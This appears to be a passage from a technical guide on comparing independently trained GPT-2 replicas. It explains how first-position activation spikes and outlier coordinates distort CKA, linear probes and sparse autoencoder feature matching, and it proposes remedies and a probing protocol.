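The appendix gives a "threshold" of 1.0, which in Google's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* (2019) sets σ to the median distance between examples. The appendix does not specify which token positions the calculation included, and this choice affects how to interpret the result.

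If the comparison included all positions, the first position could still inflate the score, though the size of its vectors would matter less. Two ordinary tokens at the median distance have a kernel value of exp(−0.5), or 0.61. An ordinary token and a first-position token are so far apart that their value is practically zero. Two first-position tokens have a value of 1 if their vectors are identical, as they would be if every prompt began with a start token, the default in the study's configuration. Every run would therefore share a pattern created by position alone. In the example with 20-token texts, RBF CKA between unrelated runs would be about 0.98 if the other vectors spread over all 768 directions, and about 0.58 if they spread over 20.

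Experiments on other data confirm that the RBF kernel is affected too. When Davari and colleagues moved one of two clusters of artificial points, linear CKA and RBF CKA with σ at the median distance both fell below 0.2. RBF CKA did not change with σ at a fifth of the median, but at that setting it captures only very local relationships. Nguyen and colleagues found that the RBF kernel tends to count dominant images as dissimilar even to one another, because their activation vectors differ in norm despite pointing in the same direction. GPT-2's first-position vectors vary much less, especially with a start token.

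Using only the last token of each prompt would exclude the spike, but would leave just 100 vectors. CKA is biased upwards in small samples, because every token's similarity with itself is high in both tables. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors spread evenly over D directions, linear CKA is about D/(D + n). With 100 vectors, that is 0.88 for 768 directions and 0.17 for 20 directions. The demo code includes a "debiased" version for small samples, which lowers the score for 100 artificial examples from 0.558 to 0.513. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), an earlier paper by Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, also uses an unbiased estimate, which sets the diagonals of the similarity tables to zero.

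Another problem is that the stability of heads is measured by cosine similarity between attention maps, while the stability of the residual stream is measured by CKA. These measures give different values for unrelated runs, so a higher score for the residual stream does not by itself mean that it is more stable. It may well be more stable, since replicas make similar predictions and every layer reads from the residual stream. A fair test would also compute RBF CKA on the heads' outputs, at the same positions and with the same number of tokens, and compare each score with its value for unrelated data.

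### Remedies and what each one discards

The remedies work best in the following order, because a spike left in place can spoil the later steps.

**Dropping the first position** from the residual stream means deleting the first row of X and Y before subtracting the means. If the software adds an end-of-text token at the start, that token's row is the one to delete. In attention maps, the first column is deleted, which lowers the similarity in the example from 0.94 to 0. The first row must also be deleted, because removing the column leaves it empty.

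This step discards the sink and the massive activation, which are also worth comparing, so the sink score and the size of the activation should be reported separately. Another token may also become dominant. Nguyen and colleagues found dominant images by ranking images on the first principal component, and ranking tokens the same way would show whether, for example, full stops now dominate.

**Renormalise the attention rows.** Without the first column, the rows no longer add up to one. Dividing by what remains restores the total:

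a′_ij = a_ij / (1 − a_i1), for j from 2 to i

This gives exactly the weights that the softmax would produce if the first position were masked and the other scores stayed the same. The only weight left in the second row is then 1 for every head, so that row should be left out too.

Renormalising discards how much attention the head gives to the rest of the text. If a head puts 98% of its attention on the first position, the other 2% grows fiftyfold, and the row counts as much as one in which the head is fully active. Much of that 2% may be irrelevant to what the head does. Such rows get little weight without renormalising, so both versions are worth computing. Any difference between them comes from rows in which at least one head puts most of its attention on the first position.

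**Standardise the coordinates.** Some coordinates are large at ordinary positions as well, and they can dominate once the first position is gone. CKA already subtracts their means but not their variation. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across tokens, calculated separately for each run:

z_i = (x_i − m_i) / D_i

The first position must be removed before this stage. If coordinate 447 is 3,000 at 1 token in 20 and near zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 654. Dividing by that would shrink ordinary variation of 5 units to less than 0.01, so the coordinate would contribute almost nothing at any other position.

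Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting cosine similarities matched human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best overall. In the last layer of GPT-2, subtracting the mean alone did not help because the outlier coordinates vary too much, and removing the largest principal components did not help significantly, however many they removed. Replacing values with their ranks improved the match in every layer, although outlier coordinates still occupy the highest or lowest ranks.

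Standardising discards the relative sizes of the coordinates. A coordinate that barely varies, and may contain mostly noise, counts as much as one that varies a lot. The result also depends on the choice of axes. If one run's activations are a rotation of another's, the standardised versions are generally not rotations of each other, so CKA between them can fall below 1.

**Fit a rotation.** One can also look for the rotation that best maps one run onto the other. Known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, this means choosing Q, a rotation that may include reflections, to minimise

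‖XQ − Y‖²

The singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the solution Q = UVᵀ. Davari and colleagues recommend this method alongside CKA because it is easier to interpret. Besides producing a score, it lets one map an individual direction from one run to the other and check whether it has the same meaning there.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found that the residual streams of independently trained transformers differ by an almost uniformly random rotation, and that a fit on a single batch of activations can align them. The models ranged from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M. In GPT-2 the rotation cannot be completely random, because each run's outliers are in a few coordinates and a random rotation would spread them out. A good fit should therefore map outlier coordinates mostly onto outlier coordinates.

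The fit is unreliable if it includes the first position. In the example with 20-token texts, a rotation that aligned only the spikes would leave an error of about 4% of the total variance, even if everything else were unrelated. Small samples also make the fit unreliable, because a rotation of 768 coordinates has 294,528 free parameters. The texts used for fitting should therefore contain many more than 768 tokens, and the error should be measured on different texts.

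Fitting a rotation between two runs discards the coordinate axes, so the fit can't show whether the runs have outliers in the same coordinates. Comparing the lists of outlier coordinates is the right way to check this. It is better to fit the rotation on unstandardised activations first, because standardising can make a rotation fit poorly when it would have fit the original activations well.

**Report results with and without each step.** For linear CKA, the scores with and without the first position are informative as a pair:

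| With first position | Without first position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The runs arrange ordinary tokens in similar ways |
| High | Low | The runs share a spike at the first position and little else |
| Low | High | Only one run has a large spike at the first position |
| Low | Low | The runs differ, or an outlier coordinate at ordinary positions dominates one of them |

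To judge whether a similarity score is high, one can compare it with the score the two runs get on different texts of equal length, with tokens paired by position. The words no longer match, so any remaining similarity comes from position, the small-sample bias or general properties of text. A score of 0.95 on matching texts means little if mismatched texts score 0.94. The same baseline works for attention maps, where it measures how much of the similarity between two heads comes from the sink and the causal mask.

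## Training probes on runs with different outliers

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, computes a score from the activation vector x, for example to tell whether a noun is singular or plural:

w · x + b

Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the offset b on labelled words and leaves the model unchanged. The probe's accuracy on new words measures how easily the probe can extract the information. Accuracy also depends on the relative sizes of the coordinates, which outliers change, so a replica with higher probe accuracy does not necessarily hold more of the information.

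### Why a probe favours large coordinates

Many probes are trained with an L2 penalty, which adds λ‖w‖² to the error to discourage large weights. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1. For a change of one standard deviation to change the score by 1, the first coordinate needs a weight of 0.01 and the second needs a weight of 1. The penalties are 0.0001λ and λ, so the large coordinate can have the same effect on the score with a 10,000th of the penalty.

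This can make two replicas with the same information give different accuracies. Take a task with two equally common classes, labelled −1 and 1. In both replicas, one coordinate always equals the label, while the sign of another matches the label only 70% of the time. The unreliable coordinate has a spread of 1 in the first replica and 100 in the second. The probe minimises

(1/n) Σ (y − w · x)² + λ‖w‖²

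where y is the label and n the number of words. With λ = 3, the results are:

| Spread of the unreliable coordinate | Contribution of the reliable coordinate | Contribution of the unreliable coordinate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.24 | ±0.08 | 100% |
| 100 | ±0.22 | ±0.31 | 70% |

In the second replica, the unreliable coordinate wins whenever the two disagree. With λ below about 2.1, both replicas would reach 100%.

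A probe's accuracy depends on how large the outliers are and what information varies with them, not on which coordinates they occupy. An L2 penalty is the same in all directions, so renumbering or even rotating a replica's coordinates leaves the accuracy unchanged.

Gradient descent fits the weights of large coordinates faster, even without a penalty. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero, each step on half the mean squared error multiplies the remaining error in a weight by 1 − ηs², where η is the learning rate and s is the coordinate's spread. With a spread of 100, η must be below 0.0002 or the weight diverges. At 0.0001, the large coordinate's weight is correct after one step, but the weight of a coordinate with a spread of 1 needs about 6,900 steps to get halfway. If training stops early, the probe barely uses the small coordinates. Adam helps by adjusting the step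 size for each weight, but if a coordinate's value is 3,000, changing its weight by 0.001 still changes the score by 3.

### What *Model Internal Sleuthing* found in GPT-2

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models, including GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, to identify each word's lexeme and inflection. The lexeme is the word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and the inflection is its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense. They recorded the residual stream at each word's last token and trained a linear probe and an MLP probe with 64 hidden units at each layer.

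The linear probe is a ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY, with λ = 0.01

X has one row per training word, and Y marks each word's correct class with a 1. The English data contain about 55,000 words, so a coordinate with a spread of 1 adds tens of thousands to the diagonal of XᵀX. A λ of 0.01 is negligible by comparison, so the penalty should give outliers almost no advantage here. The MLP is more sensitive to differences in scale because Li and Subramani trained it by gradient descent with early stopping.

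As a control, they gave each word form a random class and trained the same probes again. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorising words. The table shows the accuracies for GPT-2 small, with the control accuracies calculated from the published differences:

| Depth in the network | Inflection, linear | Inflection control, linear | Lexeme, linear | Lexeme control, linear | Lexeme, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
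| 0% | 93.9% | 59.2% | 84.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |
| 25% | 94.8% | 37.2% | 73.7% | 56.6% | 84.3% |
| 50% | 97.1% | 43.0% | 67.1% | 51.9% | 81.7% |
| 75% | 95.6% | 39.8% | 61.8% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| 100% | 90.9% | 36.2% | 53.0% | 40.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the lexeme accuracy could come from memorisation, whereas inflection is far above its control in every layer.

Li and Subramani also counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. One was enough in the middle layer of each of the three GPT-2 models, while the first layer of GPT-2 small needed 402. They connect this collapse to one component with unusually large maximum activations, which they found in the GPT-2 models and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the maximum was about 8,000. In Llama-3-8B, which shows no such collapse, the maximum was 30 to 40. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found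 that the first component explained 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer.

The first position probably explains much of this. Li and Subramani ran each sentence separately, so some of the words were at the first position. If only 2% were, and vectors had a length of 3,000 there and 100 elsewhere, the difference between the two groups would make up about 95% of the variance. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-2 also has outliers at positions after the first, so the share might not fall as far in GPT-2 as it did in Llama.

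The spike at the first position is a problem for probes trained after PCA. A common rule keeps enough principal components to explain 90% of the variance. In GPT-2's middle layer, that leaves one number per word, which may reveal little except whether the word came first. Yet the linear probe on the full vectors identified inflection with 97.1% accuracy in the same layer, so nearly all the useful information must be in the components that the rule discards. The rule could also keep one component in one replica and hundreds in another with a smaller spike. Excluding the first position, standardising and then keeping the same number of components in every replica avoids this.

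In GPT-2 small's last layer, the MLP probe's lexeme accuracy was 7.5%, which looks like a training failure because the linear probe reached 53.0% on the same vectors. Outliers are a plausible cause. Three components explain 90% of the variance in that layer, compared with 726 in Large and 914 in XL, where the MLP probe scored 55.2% and 57.1%. But concentrated variance cannot be the whole explanation, because the MLP probe scored 81.7% in GPT-2 small's middle layer. Retraining it on standardised activations would show whether the scale of the activations was responsible.

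### Removing outliers or rescaling them

An analyst can delete the outlier coordinates before training the probe, or keep them and standardise all coordinates. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that standardising cannot change whether a linear probe with an offset can separate two classes. It only makes the solution easier to find, whereas deleting a coordinate can make the classes inseparable.

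GPT-2's outliers contain information that a probe might need. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity correlate strongly with token position and punctuation. In most of the models that Macocco and colleagues studied, last-layer outliers favour frequent words. A part-of-speech probe could use either kind of information, since words like "the" are both frequent and grammatically distinctive.

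*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* fine-tuned GPT-2 on five sentence-classification tasks, then tried to solve each task using only the highest-variance coordinate and a threshold. The average accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the whole model. On sentiment, it was 91.7%, compared with 91.8%. In BERT, the same restriction lowered the average from 83.6% to 69.4%. Fine-tuning may have moved the task information into GPT-2's outlier coordinate, so the result does not show that the original model stored it there. But deleting this coordinate from a fine-tuned model could destroy the signal that a probe is meant to find.

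In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) compared both approaches on GPT-2 small, but they removed the largest 1% of principal components rather than individual coordinates. The table shows accuracy on three tasks: whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), how two sentences are logically related (MNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

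| Task | Layer | Unprocessed | Standardised | Top components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 6 | 65.0% | 81.6% | 77.0% |
| QNLI | 12 | 63.8% | 79.6% | 67.7% |
| MNLI | 6 | 65.5% | 73.0% | 71.7% |
| MNLI | 12 | 62.3% | 71.7% | 59.9% |
| SST-2 | 6 | 90.1% | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| SST-2 | 12 | 84.7% | 88.1% | 85.0% |

Standardising worked better than removal in every row, and on MNLI in layer 12, removal was worse than leaving the activations unprocessed. At the embedding layer, before the large values arise, QNLI accuracy was between 80.3% and 80.5% with all three methods. The low scores on unprocessed activations in later layers therefore seem to reflect the scale of the activations rather than a loss of information.

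Sajjad and colleagues, however, used a BiLSTM, a network that reads the sentence in both directions, rather than a linear probe. Its input was the average of each word's vectors over 50 to 200 sentences. Averaging could make the outliers more harmful, because a word that came first in just one of 50 sentences would have 60 added to its average in coordinate 447. Sajjad and colleagues expect linear probes to be even more sensitive to differences in scale, but they did not test this on GPT-2.

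Outlier dimensions can also distort a readout that has no trained penalty. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones and used the resulting direction to pick the answer that a model recognises as correct. On Gemma-3, a few very large coordinates dominated the dot product, so standardising raised accuracy from 38.9% to 73.5% (chance is 25%).

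Standardising is therefore the better default. Removing the outliers is still useful as a second measurement, because a drop in accuracy means they contained information that the other coordinates do not fully duplicate. This test needs a separate list of outlier coordinates for each replica.

### Moving a probe from one replica to another

A probe trained on one replica will not work on another without modification. Suppose the probe gives coordinate 12 a weight of 1. If that coordinate has a spread of 1 in the first replica but is an outlier with a spread of 100 in the second, it will dominate the probe's score in the second. Even without outliers, the probe would fail because the same coordinate has unrelated meanings in the two replicas.

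Fine-tuned or distilled models are different because they start from shared weights. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies a base model's probe, including its standardisation, unchanged to models derived from it. Replicas trained from scratch have no such common starting point, so they need a map between their activations first. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits one by ridge regression on neutral text without labels. To move a probe from replica A to replica B, the map has to predict A's activations from B's:

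h_A ≈ M h_B + c

Substituting this into the probe's score gives

w · h_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw) · h_B + (w · c + b)

so the new weights are Mᵀw and the new offset is w · c + b.

The spike at the first position can dominate this fit, just as it can when fitting a rotation. A map that reproduced little besides the spike could have a small error and still be useless for a probe on ordinary words. The ridge penalty makes this worse because it shrinks the rest of the map, while mapping the spike requires only small weights.

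The first position can also distort how the fit matches outlier coordinates at other positions. If a spike of 3,000 in B corresponds to one of 1,000 in A, the fitted ratio will be about one third, even for variations of a few units at ordinary positions, where the true relation may be quite different. It is therefore best to leave the first position out of this fit too.

A probe can fail to transfer even when the map between models is good. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes between Pythia models of two sizes and also tested GPT-2. The transferred probes beat random ones but did poorly on datasets about programming code and languages. Retraining them on the target model's activations fixed this, so those activations did contain the information. Evaluations should always compare a transferred probe's accuracy with that of a probe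 trained directly on the target replica.

### A protocol for probing replicas

1. **Exclude the first position.** Use the same words from the same texts in every replica, and leave out whatever token is at the first position.
2. **Standardise on the training data.** Compute each coordinate's mean and standard deviation separately for each replica and layer, using only the training words. Apply the same values to the validation and test words.
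3. **Tune the penalty for each replica.** Try values of λ across several powers of ten and choose the one with the best validation accuracy. If it is the largest or smallest value tried, extend the range. A closed-form solution avoids slow convergence.
4. **Add a shuffled-label control.** Shuffle the labels among word forms, so that every occurrence of "walked" keeps the same wrong or right label, and repeat the whole procedure. Report the real accuracy, the control accuracy and the difference.
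5. **Repeat with several probe seeds.** Use the same ten splits into training, validation and test words for every replica, so that an unusually hard test set affects all of them.

The last step is necessary because "seed" can mean the model's seed or the probe's. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), one seed sets both the data split and the probe's initial weights, so the reported spread combines the effects of both. A ridge probe has no initial weights, so only the split varies. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of this noise. It probed 11 models, including three sizes of GPT-2, for whether an answer was correct. Without retraining the models, it found a standard deviation across seeds below 0.02 for ten of them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

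To separate the two sources, first average each replica's accuracy over its R probe seeds. The variance due to model seeds is then approximately

V_model = V_means − V_probe / R

V_means is the variance of these averages across replicas. V_probe is the variance across probe seeds within a replica, after subtracting each split's average over all replicas. For example, if the standard deviation is 2 percentage points across the averages and 1.5 points across probe seeds, then with ten probe seeds per replica the model-seed spread is √(4 − 2.25/10), or about 1.9 points. One probe seed per replica is not enough to separate model-seed variation from probe-seed variation.

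Extra probe seeds do not make up for a small number of models, because fifty probes on the five small Stanford models still cover only five training runs. If replicas' accuracies are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation across model seeds runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even with no probe noise. With ten runs, as in PolyPythias, the interval narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

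## Training and matching sparse autoencoders across runs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, unlike probes, which test for information that an analyst has chosen in advance, such as whether a noun is plural. An SAE splits each activation vector into a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then read the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents. An SAE is also a network with random initial weights, so comparing SAEs from two replicas involves both the replicas' seeds and the SAEs' seeds.

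### The loss and the first position

For each activation vector x, an SAE computes feature activations f and a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, called its decoder direction, with 768 entries in GPT-2 small and a length of 1. The reconstruction is the offset b_dec plus the decoder directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises the average over tokens of

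‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j f_j

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that pushes activations towards zero, and λ sets its strength. The decoder directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty.

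Squared error gives long vectors a great deal of weight. Take a text of 128 tokens in which the first position has a norm of 3,000 and the others have a norm of 100. The first position then holds

3,000² / (3,000² + 127 × 100²) = 88%

of the total squared norm. An SAE could therefore remove most of its error by reconstructing one token in 128.

Rescaling the activations can add a second distortion. Researchers commonly divide all activations by their root-mean-square norm so that the same λ suits different models. In this example that norm is 283, which makes ordinary tokens 2.8 times shorter than if the norm had been computed from them alone. In a replica whose spike is only 1,000, perhaps because of different optimiser settings, the norm is 133 and ordinary tokens shrink by a factor of 1.3.

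Dividing activations by c divides the squared error by c² but the penalty only by c. In the original units, the loss is therefore proportional to

‖x − x̂‖² + λc Σ_j f_j

With the same λ, the penalty on ordinary tokens is 2.1 times stronger in the replica with the larger spike. Its SAE will probably use fewer features per token, which an analyst could mistake for a difference in how the two replicas represent language. TopK SAEs avoid this problem because k does not depend on scale, but the first position still supplies most of their squared error. Longer texts help only partly, since the first position still holds 47% of the squared norm at 1,024 tokens.

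### Inflated scores and wasted features

Explained variance, the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy, is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. Suppose two SAEs both reconstruct the first position perfectly but explain only half of the variance at ordinary positions. Overall explained variance would be 94% for the SAE whose activations have a first-position spike of 3,000, and 72% for the one with a spike of 1,000.

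Delisle and Tan found a similar gap in SAEs trained on GPT-2 from ten different initial states. The median SAE left only 0.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 14.9% of what they call content, the variance that remains after excluding the massive activations. In all eight training conditions, the total figure was about 4.5% of the content figure, as would be expected if content made up 4.5% of the variance and contained almost all of the error.

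Massive activations also take up features. Delisle and Tan counted the features that "tile" the first principal component, meaning that they share this one dominant direction between them. The table gives medians over the ten seeds for six of the conditions:

| Training condition | Live features | Tiling features | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, k = 64 | 2,864 | 65 | 14.9% |
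| k = 32 | 2,977 | 35 | 18.3% |
| k = 128 | 2,639 | 70.5 | 11.3% |
| One decoder direction starts on the main component | 2,106 | 1 | 16.5% |
| The same, with that direction fixed | 1,879 | 0 | 17.4% |
| Bypass | 3,072 | 0 | 14.4% |

With k at 32 or 64, the number of tiling features is close to k, as if the SAE used all k active features on a massive token to represent one direction. At k = 128, this no longer holds. Giving the main component its own feature almost eliminates tiling, but roughly 760 to 990 more features are dead, meaning they never activate. With the bypass, the SAE apparently does not have to reconstruct the main component, and there are no dead features and no tiling.

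However, the bypass improves the reconstruction of content by only half a percentage point, so massive activations did little harm to the rest of the reconstruction in this experiment. They mostly made the scores misleading and changed the number of live features, and people compare both between runs.

### How published GPT-2 SAEs treat the first position

The best-known set is by Joseph Bloom, who trained one SAE on the input to each of the 12 layers of OpenAI's GPT-2 small. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) describes ReLU SAEs with about 25,000 features each, trained with an L1 coefficient of 0.00008 on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists a context length of 128 tokens for the first SAE. Neither Bloom's post nor the model card, jbloom's *GPT2 Small SAEs*, mentions excluding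 the first position or treating it differently.

Two details of the training reduce the influence of activation spikes. Bloom started the offset b_dec at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A spike of 3,000 in each 128-token text moves the mean of its coordinate by 23 but hardly moves the geometric median. Bloom also found that the trained offsets were closer to the geometric median than to the mean.

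The other detail comes from a reader's question under the post, which quotes a line of the training code that divides each token's squared error by the token's distance from the average activation. If the SAE makes a 10% error on every token, the first position counts 900 times as much as an ordinary token with plain squared error, but only 30 times as much after the division. In a 128-token text, its share of the total error falls from 88% to 19%.

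The division also makes the error grow in proportion to the activations, as the L1 penalty does, so the balance between the two no longer depends on scale. According to Bloom's post, however, the fixed coefficient encouraged sparsity less in later layers, where activations are larger. That would be true of plain squared error, so anyone reusing this recipe on replicas should check which loss their version of the code computes.

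Bloom's results also show why explained variance is a poor guide:

| Layer whose input the SAE reconstructs, counted from 0 | Variance explained | Active features per token | Model's loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 3.48 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 57 | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.1% | 54 | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 3.57 |

GPT-2's normal loss on this text is about 3.3. The SAE for layer 3 explains more variance than the one for layer 7, but it worsens the predictions slightly more. The first position may partly explain this, because its share of the variance falls as ordinary vectors grow from layer to layer.

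*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* plots the average feature activation at each position for Bloom's last-layer SAE, and the average is clearly highest at the first token. It then trains TopK SAEs on normalised inputs to reduce this effect. If the normalisation gives every token's vector the same length, the first position contributes only 1/128 (0.8%) of the total squared norm in a 128-token sequence. However, the SAE can then no longer represent real differences in length between ordinary tokens' vectors.

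Other studies use a single scale for all tokens. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing activations by a common root-mean-square value for the smallest of its four models. GPT-2 small is one of the other three. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean and standard deviation of an initial batch of activations. A single scale leaves the first position's share of the squared error unchanged. Neuronpedia lists sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small from OpenAI and Apollo Research, whose training code would need the same check.

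Readers who tested Bloom's SAEs on longer texts also found that the reconstructions became much worse after 128 tokens. One suspected that short training texts and GPT-2's learned position embeddings together caused this. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* supports this explanation. Some features in the first layer's SAE respond to a token's position, and beyond the training length they respond as if the token came much earlier. SAEs for different replicas should therefore be trained with the same context length and never run on longer texts.

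### How much SAEs differ on a single model

Two SAEs trained on the same model learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met these criteria, and 30% did in an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

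Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret, so a clear interpretation does not mean that a feature will reappear in another run. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and rose with longer training. In an earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the differences to the many local minima of the SAE loss.

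Gerasimov and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of the residual stream, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. Again, only the initial weights differed. They estimated each feature's chance of reappearing as

p_i = (number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95

The average was about 0.75, but most features were near one end of the scale or the other. In the table, a stable feature reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and an unstable one in at most 5%:

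| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but reconstruct less well. Training for 10 billion tokens still left about 8% of TopK features unstable.

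The unstable features contributed little to GPT-2's performance. Removing them from the reconstruction raised its loss much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. As a group, the unstable features occupied nearly the same low-dimensional subspace of the activations in every SAE, but each SAE divided that subspace into features differently. Two replicas could likewise share a subspace but none of the individual features in it.

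Suvorikova and colleagues studied which features account for the disagreement between seeds, using five SAEs for each of two dictionary sizes in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a 33-million-parameter model. They weighted each feature by its energy, the average of its squared activation. In GPT-2, 6 to 11 of the thousands of features held half of the energy. Across the three models, the features holding the top half of the energy accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement, while those holding the bottom tenth accounted for 28% to 40%. An average that counts every feature equally therefore mostly describes features that are rarely or weakly active.

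Match rates vary widely between studies. In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, two seeds shared 83% of features with a dictionary size of 3,072 and 55% with a size of 12,288. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports only 1.1% to 3.9% for Gemma 3 and Llama models, under a rule that requires two features to be each other's nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. As the researchers removed more of a model's weights, the match rate still fell in almost the same way for every pair of seeds, so a trend can be reproducible even when most of the features behind it are not.

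The SAE's design also affects how well SAEs trained from different seeds agree. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several types on GPT-2 small with about 32 active features per token. On one measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, ReLU SAEs scored 0.86, TopK SAEs 0.79, and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, 0.69. MP-SAE reconstructed the activations best, explaining 98% of the variance, but had the lowest agreement at 0.64.

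However, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that models have a fixed set of basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. In two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, about 70% of the roughly 4,000 features in one SAE had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. If this holds for GPT-2, common features are the most likely to show real agreement between replicas.

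The training text can affect which features an SAE learns more than the seed does. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their features. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that SAEs trained on OpenWebText and TinyStories (simple children's stories) shared 15%, far below the rate for two seeds on the same text. Some studies vary the initial weights and the text samples together. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the source of Apollo's GPT-2 SAEs, the seed sets both.

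The published rates therefore cannot serve as a baseline for a new comparison. If two GPT-2 replicas share 50% of their features, the replicas could differ a lot or not at all, depending on how many features two SAEs of the same design share when trained on the same replica.

### Matching features between replicas

All these studies could compare decoder directions because their SAEs were trained on the same model. This comparison fails between replicas because their coordinates don't correspond. The cosine similarity between two unrelated directions typically has a magnitude of 1/√768, or 0.036, and the best of 24,576 unrelated candidates would reach only about 0.15. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore find almost no matches between replicas, even if they had learned exactly the same features.

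The features for the first position show most clearly that cosine similarity can miss features with the same function. Every replica probably has some, but their decoder directions point along that replica's own outlier coordinates, so their cosine similarity across replicas is close to zero. One solution is to fit a rotation between the replicas and apply it to the decoder directions, but errors in the fit then look like missing features.

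Matching by activations avoids the coordinates altogether. Both replicas process the same tokens, and each SAE gives a list of activations for every feature, with one number per token. The similarity of feature j in one replica and feature k in the other is the correlation of their lists:

ρ_jk = cov(f_j, f′_k) / (σ_j σ′_k)

*SharedSAE* (2026) uses this correlation for SAEs trained separately on different language models. It includes tokens at which either feature is zero, because activity in only one of the two features is a real disagreement. It matches each feature to the most correlated feature in the other model, provided that both are active at least ten times. Several features can have the same match, so the result is an upper limit on what one-to-one matching could achieve.

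The first position also has to be left out when computing correlations between features. Suppose two features both have an activation of 500 at the first position of every 128-token text. At other positions, each has an activation of 20 on 1% of tokens, and they are never active on the same token. Their correlation across all positions is still 0.998.

Comparing features by their activations can give different results from comparing them by their decoder directions, even within one model. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two features can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together. The first case arises when one SAE splits a feature by context, such as into a version for legal texts and another for news. In SAEs with 64 features on a very small model, 1% of features had a partner with a decoder cosine of 0.7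 or more, while about 30% had one with an activation similarity that high. A baseline computed within one replica must therefore use the same similarity measure as the comparison between replicas.

Features that are active on the same words can still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also have matching effects when removed. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The test suits GPT-2 replicas well because every run outputs scores for the same 50,257 tokens.

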